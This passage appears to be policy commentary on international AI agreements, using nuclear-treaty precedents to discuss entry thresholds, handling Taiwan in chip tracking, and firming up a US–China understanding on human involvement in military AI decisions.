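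The terms for joining a treaty can do lasting damage. Because of the NPT's cut-off date, France and China could join as recognised nuclear powers, while India could join only by giving up its weapons. If an AI agreement granted special rights to the countries that led on a certain date, it would encourage others to race to meet that date, and those that missed it would have a grievance. Applying the same thresholds to every country's models would avoid this, though the leading countries would have to accept the same inspections as everyone else.

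Tracking chips would be almost pointless without Taiwan, but China would reject any text that treated Taiwan as a state. There are two Cold War precedents for handling this. The test ban treaty let governments sign in different capitals. After Taipei lost its place in the United Nations, the International Atomic Energy Agency kept inspecting Taiwan's nuclear plants under an arrangement that included the United States, without settling who governed China.

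Parallel pledges are the quickest option, provided they are as specific as France's promise to stop atmospheric tests. France's promise to behave like a party to the NPT was too vague.

By that standard, the Shenzhen understanding on military AI is still weak. Its clearest wording comes from one American minister on television, and he did not define a "major" action or say what human involvement means. The two governments could each publish the same sentence in English and Chinese, say which decisions it covers, and make it binding on their own armed forces. This would not require a new institution or a vote in the US Senate. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
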